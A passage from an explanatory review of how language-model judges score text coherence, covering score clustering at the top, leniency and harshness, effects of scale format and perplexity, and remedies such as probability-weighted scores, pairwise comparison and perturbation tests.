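Surprisingly, Qwen3-235B's crowded scores ranked solutions almost as well as GPT-OSS-120B's. Son and colleagues measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50 percent. Qwen3-235B reached 69.5 percent and GPT-OSS-120B 71.4 percent. The researchers averaged 64 runs per solution, which probably helped Qwen3-235B. Averaging separates a solution that always gets 10 from one that occasionally gets 9, while a single run would often give both a 10.

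With coherence too, one judge can give many texts the top score where another doesn't, even with the same texts and instructions. The mathematics result doesn't show which judges would do this for coherence, because finding an error in research mathematics takes specialist knowledge, whereas a reader can often see that a paragraph jumps about without knowing the subject. The Qwen judges might use the whole scale for coherence, and the GPT-OSS judges might not.

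Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above its average but their own method had scored below average. Of these, 80 were missing intermediate steps. A gap between one claim and the next is much like a coherence fault, and GPT-OSS-120B seems to have missed such gaps in otherwise polished arguments. That proportion isn't typical of wrong solutions in general, because the researchers picked cases where the two methods disagreed.

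Older models could be even worse at telling good answers from bad ones. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) had several models score answers for logical correctness. Only GPT-4 gave illogical answers low scores, while the other models mostly gave them high scores.

Language models are often, but not always, more lenient than human raters. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers higher than human experts did. The rubric mostly deducts points for errors, so these judges were overlooking mistakes. Grok 4.3 was only 2 percent too high on average because its overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, but its individual scores were off by 13 percentage points, the most of any judge.

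On Brazilian school-leaving essays, by contrast, most judges were harsh. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human graders on the ENEM exam's scale of 0 to 1000. Only Llama 3.3 70B was lenient, by 30 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 189 points too low. The judges' scores also differed less between weak and strong essays than the human scores did. On average, they were 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Chance explains part of this pattern, because essays that human graders happened to overrate are more likely to be in the top fifth, but it is unlikely to explain a 216-point gap.

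*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier findings that LLM judges avoid both ends of a scale. Language models therefore do not give top marks as a general rule. A judge that scores student essays harshly might still give full marks to a short, orderly answer from another model, and only a test on the texts in question can show whether it does.

### The scale or the prompt may push scores up

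When a scale doesn't describe its levels, as in CAPITU, the judge has to apply its own standard. Even when the top level is described, the description can be too easy to meet. In the steering study, the judge gave full marks to nine answers in ten, but it may have been following its rubric, which required only intelligible, connected ideas.

Murugadoss and colleagues found that describing the score levels in the prompt made little difference to how well model judges agreed with people. Across their datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 when the prompt only named the quality and 0.469 when it included the full rubric. But descriptions could still affect how many texts get top marks, because the correlation would stay the same if they lowered every score by one point.

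The choice of numbers matters too. Kim and colleagues kept the texts, the judge and the wording of the prompt fixed and changed only the range of permitted scores. They compared 13 main formats, then varied the end points further. The prompt asked for a single score for correctness, completeness and quality, and described no levels. GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 of its own answers:

| Permitted range | Most common score | Share of all scores | Position of that score on a 0–100 scale |
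|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |

The judge tended to give 7.0 whether or not it was the highest score available. Raising both ends of the range by 0.2 therefore turned most of the perfect scores into 80s, although the answers hadn't changed.

More ordinary changes had smaller effects. For a set of writing tasks, the average score after conversion to a common scale was 89.9 with the 0 to 5 scale and 86.0 with the 0 to 1 scale. A converted average of 90 from one scale therefore doesn't mean quite the same as 90 from another.

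Defining the top score can make it more common, even when the definition is demanding. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 3.0 percent of its answers to the difficult prompts when the instructions only listed the permitted values. The share was 24.2 percent when the instructions reserved the maximum for a "fully correct, perfect answer". This wording overcame the model's tendency to choose 7.0.

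The eight models kept the same order under all six formats that Kim and colleagues compared, on both the difficult prompts and a set of mathematics problems. But neighbouring models in those rankings were at least 1.8 points apart on the scale from 0 to 5. The top three models in CAPITU's final ranking are within 1.4 points of each other on coherence, so their order may still change with the format.

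Stronger judges were generally better at telling correct answers from wrong ones and reacted less to the scoring format. Kim and colleagues tested 17 judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers. GPT-5.4 scored a correct answer above a wrong one 93.4 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 69.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the scoring range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7 percent of GPT-5.4's scores and 99.1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's by more than ten points on the 100-point scale. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen3 judge, which reacted less than two larger ones.

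CAPITU's judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored correct answers above wrong ones 89.8 percent of the time, not far behind GPT-5.4. But its average scores for the two groups differed by only 44.7 points out of 100, compared with 75.1 for GPT-5.4. A judge like this can rank the better text higher most of the time and still give both texts high scores. The result may overstate how well GPT-4o-mini judges coherence, because the prompt included the reference answer where one existed, and there is no reference answer for coherence.

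Older models showed similar habits on finer scales. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 score SummEval summaries from 1 to 100. Among 64,000 scores, 90 and 95 were far more common than numbers like 92, and the models almost never gave a score from 1 to 60. School marks follow a similar pattern, so the models may have learned it from human writing. The quality of the summaries can't fully explain the high scores, because experts gave many of SummEval's systems middling scores for coherence. However, the 64,000 scores seem to cover several qualities, and most of the summaries did deserve high marks for fluency.

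When a model is asked for several scores at once, a high score for one quality can also raise the scores for others. When GPT-4 scored coherence and then factual consistency in the same response, the two scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 in the human ratings. Asking for fluency first could raise the coherence score of any well-phrased text in the same way.

Finally, keeping only the judge's most likely score can turn a difference into a tie. Two texts both get a 5 even if the probability of that score is 95 percent for one and 55 percent for the other. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten GPT-4 scores per summary raised the Kendall correlation with expert coherence scores from 0.332 to 0.422 on a five-point scale, which suggests that single scores leave out useful information.

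### The judge may reward familiar wording

Language models learn by predicting text, so they may favour text that is easy to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in six, the perplexity would be 6. Lower values mean more predictable text.

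Stureborg and colleagues grouped the SummEval summaries by coherence score, once using GPT-4's scores and once using the experts', and calculated the average perplexity of each group with an earlier OpenAI model:

| Coherence score | Perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's scores | Perplexity, grouped by experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no summaries | 7.03 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
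| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Perplexity falls in both columns as the scores rise, but it falls much more steeply for GPT-4 than for the experts, which is a sign of bias. Some link between coherence and low perplexity is reasonable, because a sentence that follows from the previous one is easier to predict. Murugadoss and colleagues found that, for qualities like fluency and readability, perplexity correlated more strongly with human ratings than prompted scores did (0.51 against 0.44 on average).

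GPT-4 also tended to give higher scores to summaries of more predictable articles, meaning those with lower perplexity. The articles' perplexity fell from 8.32 for summaries it scored 2 to 6.51 for those it scored 5. For the experts' scores, the corresponding figures were almost equal, at 7.67 and 7.63. This pattern is harder to justify, because how predictable an article is shouldn't affect whether its summary is coherent.

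Later that year, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found a similar pattern in pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers. The researchers sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and checked how often judges and people preferred each answer. Four of the six judges in the main test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tested separately, showed the same tendency. This suggests that a model may appear to prefer its own writing because that writing is predictable to it. GPT-4 had the strongest preference for its own answers, but the researchers couldn't test this explanation on it because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

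Results from newer studies fit this explanation but don't test it directly. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), LLM judges gave higher scores than human experts did to their own feedback, and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants. The study attributes this to familiarity, citing the 2024 work. The judges also rated two teaching assistants about equally, although human evaluators saw a substantial difference between them.

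In the mathematics study, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the expert's correct solution beat the average wrong solution on only 48.6 percent of problems, while the average of all the correct solutions beat it on 81.4 percent. Son and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of style, since experts often write tersely. Familiarity could be part of the cause, but the rubric also required complete arguments, so terse solutions may have lost marks for leaving out steps.

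A proper test would have to measure perplexity carefully. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges, warns that joining a question to a stored answer can make the answer's perplexity artificially high. Its procedure first lets the model answer naturally, so that an unusual format doesn't raise the perplexity of unsurprising content.

If current judges still prefer predictable wording, that preference could raise the scores of nearly all LLM-written text, since models trained on similar data tend to write in similar ways. But none of these studies measured whether predictable wording is why so many texts now get top marks for coherence, so this is the least certain of the four explanations.

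### Telling the explanations apart

The first step is to give the same judge, under the same rubric, texts known to be less coherent, such as good texts with their sentences in the wrong order. If these score clearly lower, the judge can detect faults of that size, and the original texts probably don't have them. These texts should include mild faults as well as severe ones, because a judge that detects a scrambled page may miss one misplaced paragraph. CAPITU leaves human validation of its coherence scores to future work, but its released evaluation code would make this step fairly easy.

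If the scores barely fall, the researcher can score both sets of texts again, first with a different judge and the original rubric, then with the original judge and a stricter rubric. The original judge is probably the cause if the gap between the two sets' scores widens with the new judge, and the original scale is probably the cause if it widens with the stricter rubric. This gap matters more than the overall spread of scores, because a judge that picked scores at random would also use the whole scale.

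Testing whether familiar wording raises the scores requires a separate comparison, because a new judge may have learned from much the same text as the old one. The researcher can rewrite some texts in less predictable wording, keeping their content and order, and have people confirm that the rewrites are as coherent as the originals. If the scores still fall, the more predictable wording was raising them.

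Changing only one thing at a time can still mislead, because the same change affects judges' scores differently. Mehrabi and colleagues had their four judges score the same summaries with different styles of prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variation in scores, the style of prompt for 5.7 percent, and particular combinations of the two for another 16.5 percent. For instance, Gemma 3 27B gave much lower scores than the other judges with a plain prompt, but not with the other prompts. All the prompts used the same rubric, so the figures don't show how much a new rubric would affect scores.

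Testing both judges with both rubrics is therefore safer. The steering study changed the judge and the rubric together, so this would take two more rounds of scoring on the same answers, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new rubric and one by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the old rubric.

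## Can a different way of scoring bring the lost differences back?

Two texts with the same coherence score may have produced different probabilities inside the judge, or the judge might pick one of them if given both together. Researchers use several methods to try to recover such differences, changing either what they ask the judge or how a program turns its output into a number. None of these methods helps if the texts are equally coherent or if the judge misses the fault that makes one less coherent.

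### Using all of the judge's probabilities

Probability-weighted scoring keeps the probabilities that a single score leaves out. It multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

Score = Σ p(s) × s

Here s is a score on the scale and p(s) is the probability the judge gives it. In this invented example, both texts would ordinarily get a 5:

| Text | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
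|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 10% | 90% | 5 | 4.9 |
| Second | 15% | 30% | 55% | 5 | 4.4 |

The method goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which tried it on SummEval. Ordinary scoring had two faults, according to the paper. One score often dominated, and the judge gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. The correlations with expert coherence scores were:

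| Judge | Score | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Single | 0.359 | 0.313 |
| GPT-3.5 | Weighted | 0.440 | 0.335 |
| GPT-4 | Single | 0.560 | 0.472 |
| GPT-4 | Weighted | 0.582 | 0.457 |

Weighting raised both the Spearman and Kendall correlations for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it raised the Spearman correlation slightly but lowered the Kendall correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, and they may be right. Some versions of the Kendall statistic give tied pairs little weight, so a judge that gives tied scores on the hard cases is measured mostly on the easy ones. Stureborg and colleagues, though, found that averaging ten GPT-4 scores raised the Kendall correlation for coherence. On this evidence, weighting probably helps a strong judge a little.

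Weighting takes little extra compute if the model's provider reveals the probabilities. GPT-4's provider didn't at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran the model 20 times per summary and counted how often each score came up. For the second text in the example, the average of 20 scores would typically miss the true 4.4 by about 0.16, which is accurate enough to tell 4.4 from 4.9 but not 4.85 from 4.9. CAPITU's researchers would probably have to run their model repeatedly too, because a score like 0.95 usually takes more than one token, so there is no single set of digit probabilities to read.

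Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran a broader test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had four language models judge pairs of chatbot answers in which human annotators had already identified the better answer. The weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without first explaining its reasoning, using the weighted average raised accuracy from 84.0 to 88.0 percent.

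The gain was smaller, from 85.1 to 87.4 percent, when GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring. Once a model has written a criticism such as "the second paragraph wanders", it tends to put nearly all its probability on one score. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Wang, Zhang and Choi used only one piece of reasoning per judgment, so averaging over several might restore some of the spread, though it would take more computation.

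*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with a finer scale. The judge scores from 1 to 100, and a program rescales the probabilities of the valid scores to sum to 1, then converts the weighted average back to the original five-point scale. *TrustJudge* also proves that two sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score but different averages, as the example above shows.

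Its main measure is how often separate scores conflict with a direct comparison of the same two answers. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3 percent of pairs to 14.9 percent. G-EVAL-style weighting alone reduced them to 15.8 percent, so the additions contributed little.

The fall is also less impressive than it looks, because a pair counts as a conflict if the two scores are equal and the direct comparison picks a winner. Breaking these ties by coin toss would put about half of them in the order the comparison chose, lowering the conflict rate without adding any information. Closeness to reference scores that people had checked is a better measure. For the two strongest judges, TrustJudge's scores were closer than the ordinary ones in 50.3 to 55.6 percent of cases, a small lead. The paper tests coherence but reports only an average over coherence, factuality and helpfulness.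 On that average, Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate fell from 52.2 to 41.5 percent, which is still high.

### Correcting one model with another

Contrastive decoding is meant for a judge with a habit of choosing a particular number. Fujinuma found such habits in small and medium-sized models scoring SummEval summaries for coherence. On a scale from 2 to 6, for instance, two Llama models gave mostly 4s. Models from the same family tended to share a favourite, so a smaller relative can show how much of a score's probability comes from habit. The corrected value for each score is

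log p_main − λ log p_assistant

where p_main is the judge's probability for that score, p_assistant is the smaller model's, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The program picks the score with the highest value. Suppose the judge gives 4 a probability of 50 percent and 5 a probability of 45 percent, while the smaller model gives them 80 and 10 percent. With λ at 0.1, the corrected values are −0.67 for 4 and −0.57 for 5, so the text now gets a 5.

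Here are the Spearman correlations with the experts' coherence scores for Qwen2.5-14B, alone and corrected with the 3B version:

| Scale | Alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the two unusual scales, and a researcher could get a higher correlation than either corrected figure just by using a scale of 1 to 5. Correction by a 1B model did improve Llama-3.1-8B on the usual scale, from 0.309 to 0.390, but made it slightly worse on two of the other three.

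The smaller model can help even when it scores badly on its own. Qwen2.5-3B failed to produce a usable score for about 98 percent of the summaries, yet its probabilities still helped. But using the better 7B model to correct the 14B one on the 1 to 5 scale lowered the correlation to 0.282, perhaps because the correction also penalised scores that both models had got right.

This remedy requires two models of the same family and access to the probabilities of both, which rules out many commercial judges. Fujinuma also tuned the settings for each pair of models and each scale on a tenth of SummEval's articles, presumably against the expert scores. A team without human ratings would have nothing to tune against. In these experiments, the most common scores were usually in the lower or middle part of the scale, so it's unclear whether the correction would reduce clustering at the top. It could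 do so only if the smaller model also tended to give top marks.

### Changing the scale

If five points are too few, a researcher could give the judge a scale with more. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scales on six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the scales differed in range, not in how finely raters could score.

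The study measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient. This is near 1 when raters give each item almost the same score, and it falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other, which an ordinary correlation would ignore. The agreement between the average human score and the average model score was:

| Scale | All six benchmarks | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
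| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend a 0 to 5 scale overall, but note that the best scale can depend on the task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, 0 to 10 came first. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so the small gaps between scales shouldn't be given much weight. The lower agreement on SummEval matters more for coherence. Whichever scale they used, models and people agreed far less about summaries than they did overall, and the study doesn't separate coherence from other qualities.

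A longer scale doesn't guarantee finer scores either, because a judge may use only a few of the numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two answers to the same question that were similar in quality got identical scores 66.5 percent of the time. When Wang, Zhang and Choi went from a 9-point to a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20 percent of pairs instead of 17, although Llama-3.1-8B's ties fell from 35 to 24 percent.

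### Comparing texts directly

Pairwise comparison avoids the ceiling because there is no top score to give. In the earlier invented example, the experts gave system D more fives than system C, but the judge gave every text from both systems a 5. Pairwise comparison could recover that difference. A perfect pairwise judge comparing texts drawn at random from the two systems would prefer D's text 42 percent of the time and C's 12 percent of the time, with ties in the remaining 46 percent.

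In practice, direct comparison breaks many ties. When Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, scoring each answer separately left 59.8 percent of the pairs tied, while comparing the two answers directly left 3.9 percent tied. But 500 of the pairs were easy because they set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one. Direct comparison also didn't always help when the task was to choose the best of four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

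To turn wins into a ranking, a researcher can count each system's share of wins, with a tie as half a win. The Bradley–Terry model goes further and estimates a strength for each text or system, so that the chance of i beating j depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. System D's share against C is 42 percent plus half of 46, or 65 percent, which corresponds to a gap in strength of about 0.62. Two texts that were never compared directly can still be ranked if both were compared with the same other texts, so nobody has to compare every pair.

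*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) applied a related model to student essays and reported one of the most striking results in favour of comparison. A language model picked the better essay in each of a sample of pairs. A small neural network learned from these choices to give each essay a strength, which was then rescaled to the grading scale. The method was tested on essays by learners of English that people had graded low, medium or high. Llama-3.1-8B's agreement with the human grades was 0.021 when it scored essays directly and 0.633 when it compared them. Agreement was measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which confusing low with high counts four times as much as confusing low with medium.

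The figure of 0.021 comes from a very weak baseline, however. Shibata and Miyamura also tested a method that scores one essay at a time but uses a separate rubric for each trait of good writing and then combines the scores:

| Judge | Measure | Direct score | Trait-by-trait score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weighted kappa | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Spearman | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
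| GPT-4o-mini | Weighted kappa | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Spearman | 0.164 | 0.696 | 0.729 |

The Spearman rows measure only how well each method orders the essays, and the trait-by-trait scores come close to the comparisons on that measure. Most of the remaining difference in kappa therefore comes from where the grades fell on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found something similar for reviews of research papers. Comparison agreed better with human scores, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration, so it had come from the placement of the scores rather than a better ordering. On a second collection of essays, written by school students, however, GPT-4o's comparisons also ordered the essays clearly better than its trait-by-trait scores did (0.732 against 0.589).

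These essay figures show that a judge with useless direct scores can still make useful comparisons, as GPT-4o-mini, CAPITU's judge, does. But the figures all concern overall quality, so they don't show that GPT-4o-mini can compare coherence.

### What comparisons get wrong

The order of the two texts can change the model's judgment. When Shibata and Miyamura swapped the essays, GPT-4o changed between 10 and 17 percent of its judgments, depending on the collection, and Mistral-7B changed 51 percent on the learners' essays. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), where models chose the more relevant of two passages, swapping the order produced inconsistent preferences in roughly 24 to 45 percent of cases. Researchers can ask in both orders and record a tie when the answers differ. This brings back some of the ties that comparison was meant to remove, but the remaining judgments are more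 trustworthy. In the passage study, even the weakest model was right more than 85 percent of the time, excluding ties.

Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but then prefer C to A. It may also rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but still pick a winner between A and C. *TrustJudge* found at least one of these contradictions in 11.7 percent of sets of four answers when GPT-4o was the judge. Most contradictions in the study involved ties. Adding up the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both orders of presenting the answers, then choosing the most probable outcome, cut GPT-4o's share to 2.8 percent. A ranking model like Bradley–Terry produces a consistent ranking even from contradictory verdicts, so researchers should report the contradictions as well.

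Small judge models may do better when they score each answer separately than when they compare two answers. On one of the two benchmarks that Wang, Zhang and Choi used, Llama-3.1-8B was 74.2 percent accurate when it named the better answer and 79.3 percent accurate with weighted separate scores. GPT-4o's best pairwise accuracy was 90.5 percent, only 2.5 points higher than its accuracy with weighted separate scores.

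Finally, strengths have no absolute level. Adding 10 to every strength leaves each predicted chance of winning unchanged, so a ranking can't show that, for example, all 18 models write coherently. Stretching the strengths over a grading scale, as Shibata and Miyamura did, only works if the sample covers the whole range of quality. If CAPITU did this with answers that were all excellent, the least excellent would get the lowest mark, and the scale would exaggerate trivial differences. Including a few reference texts of known quality in the comparisons would give the strengths some fixed points.

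### Making the judge list the breaks

A rubric can also require the judge to find specific faults before it gives a score. For coherence, the judge would quote each pair of sentences that don't connect, point out any paragraph that leaves the topic, and then score the text based on what it found. In the story of Marta and her bicycle, it would have to point out that "Therefore the river was cold this morning" doesn't follow from anything before it. A reader can then check each reported fault against the text, which is impossible with only a score of 4.

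The evidence for this remedy is indirect. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently improved their correlation with human ratings. In *G-EVAL*, GPT-4 followed a list of evaluation steps that it had written itself. Removing those steps lowered the Spearman correlation for coherence only from 0.582 to 0.564, while removing the description lowered it to 0.513. The large improvement from trait-by-trait rubrics in the essay study also gives the remedy some support, though those rubrics divide overall writing quality into traits and don't list breaks.

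Detailed instructions can include criteria other than coherence. One step in *G-EVAL* has the judge check whether the summary "covers the main topic and key points" of the article, which is a test of relevance.

Listing faults also works only if the judge can find them. The judges of Arabic answers described earlier overlooked mistakes under a rubric based on deductions, and GPT-OSS-120B missed gaps in mathematical arguments. A judge told to look for breaks may also report some in a text that has none. Writing out the faults takes more computing. Wang, Zhang and Choi observed a loss of spread after reasoning, which suggests that fault lists and probability weighting won't combine well unless the researcher averages several runs.

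### A wider spread may be noise

Adding a small random number to every score would break all the ties without adding any information about the texts. Each remedy therefore needs evidence that the differences it adds are real. A good test is to take pairs that the old method tied, where the better text is already known, and count how often the new method picks it. A method that only adds noise will pick the better text about half the time.

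Two of the remedies have passed this test for general quality. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on the nine-point scale, its weighted scores were higher for the better answer about 72 percent of the time. Landesberg examined 3,662 pairs on which GPT-5's separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. Direct comparison was right on 78.5 percent of them, with accuracy ranging from 66.3 percent for pairs with similar reference scores to 94.1 percent for pairs with very different ones. The lower figure is more relevant to a benchmark like CAPITU, because its leading models probably write about equally well.

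Beating chance on general quality doesn't show that the new differences reflect coherence. A judge that breaks ties in favour of longer answers or more familiar wording could also beat chance if people tend to prefer those answers. Weighted scores can carry this kind of bias. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score even when human judges had preferred the writer's. Those human judges agreed with each other very little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07), so their preferences are an unreliable standard. But repeating the scoring would not remove a gap that always favours the same kind of author.

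For coherence, the known pairs need to differ in how well their sentences hang together and in as little else as possible. The SummEval correlations come closest to such a test, and they show modest gains from weighting and, on the usual scale, mixed results from contrastive decoding. Shibata and Miyamura conclude that nobody can measure the accuracy of their own method without human grades, so anyone who wants to use it on a new set of essays should first grade some by hand.

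## What can be tested without any human ratings?

Without human ratings, a researcher can test whether a language model gives a good summary a lower score after its sentences are put in random order. The researcher can also check that two copies of the same text get the same score, and that the score doesn't depend on small changes in the wording of the prompt. These tests are inexpensive, and failing one is strong evidence against using the model to judge coherence. Passing is harder to interpret, because a model can pass several of them while ignoring coherence.

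### Damaging texts on purpose

In a perturbation test, a researcher damages texts in a known way, has the judge score the original and damaged versions separately, and checks whether the damaged ones score lower. The type of damage determines what the test measures. Shuffling sentences leaves each one intact, so poor grammar can't explain a lower score. Inserting a contradiction tests whether the judge detects conflicting sentences, which may be far apart. Removing links such as "however" is less informative, because readers can often infer the connection themselves. If the score falls sharply after such a removal, the judge may be measuring cohesion rather than coherence. Adding "therefore" between unrelated sentences can also reveal this problem, because it shouldn't raise the score.

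Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark* (short for Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation), ran a graded version of this test on 12 language models. For one of their six datasets, they took 100 reference summaries from SummEval and deleted letters, added typing errors, replaced real names with invented ones, introduced grammatical errors and reordered sentences, usually in a minor and a major version. The summaries averaged four sentences; minor reordering shuffled two of the sentences and major reordering shuffled all of them. They also had GPT-4 Turbo rephrase a sentence and put the new version right after the original, to make the summary repetitive. Each model then scored the original and damaged summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

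To decide whether a model had noticed the damage, the researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each text, a program subtracts the damaged version's score from the original's. It ranks these differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the ranks of the falls with the ranks of the rises. If the damage made no difference, the two should roughly balance. The resulting p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this strong if the damage had no effect on the scores. DHP converts it into a discernment score:

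D = log(p) / log(0.05)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a discernment score of 1, the threshold for passing, and a p-value of 0.0025 gives 2. Most models averaged above 1, and GPT-4 Turbo did best on nearly every task. On summaries of scientific articles, it was the only model that scored above 1 for every kind of damage.

These results don't show how well the models judge coherence, because the benchmark combines the p-values for all four qualities and publishes no score for coherence alone. One of its two ways of combining them is a weighted harmonic mean:

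p = 1 / Σ(wᵢ / pᵢ)

The weights wᵢ come from ten experts, who chose the quality that each kind of damage should affect most. Small p-values dominate this kind of average. Suppose nine experts choose coherence and one chooses fluency. If the damage doesn't significantly change the coherence scores (p = 0.4) but does change the fluency scores (p = 0.001), the combined p-value is about 0.01 and the discernment score is 1.5, so the judge passes despite failing to detect the fault in coherence.

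A judge can also get a high discernment score while missing most of the damage, because the usual form of the Wilcoxon test drops pairs with equal scores. For example, if a judge gives the top score to both versions of 90 texts and takes one point off the damaged version of another ten, the p-value is 1 in 1,024 and the discernment score is 2.3. Researchers should therefore report the share of texts whose scores fell and the average drop as well as the p-value.

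Passing doesn't show that the scores are at the right level either, since lenient and harsh judges can both give damaged text lower scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced names in the SummEval summaries with fictional ones, all five judges they compared gave lower scores. But Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen went from high scores to moderate ones, while GPT-4 Turbo and Vicuna went from moderate scores to much lower ones.

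### Damage compared with harmless editing

A judge might lower its score after any edit, so a perturbation test also needs harmless edits for comparison. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless edits. It introduces CHORD, which measures how far a collection of generated texts is from human writing, and compares it with ordinary LLM judges.

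The researchers took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, and damaged them in nine ways. For four of these, a language model rewrote up to three sentences per passage, for instance to contradict another sentence or change the subject. For the harmless edits, the same model paraphrased up to three sentences without changing their meaning. The direct judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each passage from 0 to 10. They also ran Qwen3.5-27B with a version of *G-EVAL*'s probability-weighted scoring.

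For each kind of edit, they measured the gap between the average score of the edited passages and that of a human reference set. They expressed it relative to the gaps that arise between two separate samples of unedited human text:

z = (gap − mean gap between human samples) / standard deviation of those gaps

At the highest severity of each kind of damage, the z values were:

| Edit | Direct judge | *G-EVAL* method |
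|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reversed cause and effect | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Contradiction | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Topic drift | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Broken transition | 26.0 | 33.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | 28.1 | 41.4 |
| Shuffled words | 40.0 | 49.2 |
| Repeated sentences | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Sentences from small text generators | 49.0 | 75.4 |
| Sentences from unrelated documents | 53.0 | 77.6 |

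Both methods detected all nine kinds of damage and hardly reacted to the paraphrases. CHORD gave larger values for damage, such as 84.3 for contradictions, but also for harmless paraphrasing (6.0). CHORD measures a distance for a whole collection of texts, so it can't replace a score for a single text.

This is good evidence that a mid-sized open model can detect serious coherence faults across a few hundred texts. It is weaker evidence about single texts, because averaging over many texts makes even a small drop in scores detectable. In another experiment in the same paper, a z of 19.9 corresponded to a drop from 3.96 to 2.02 on the ten-point scale. If z-values convert to points at a similar rate here, reversing cause and effect lowered the average score by only about one point.

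The direct judge's prompt also covers "overall quality", so passages with shuffled words may have lost points for grammar. Some of the damage may also be a poor test of coherence. The paper's example of reversed cause and effect changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time", which alters the meaning but doesn't necessarily make the passage less coherent. Its example of a broken transition adds that the moon is made of green cheese, which any judge should catch.

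The editing model and the judge also both come from the Qwen family, so the judge might recognise the editing model's style. Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with a Mistral model to rule this out for CHORD, but they don't report the judges' scores on those texts. They also give the judges' results only for the most severe damage.

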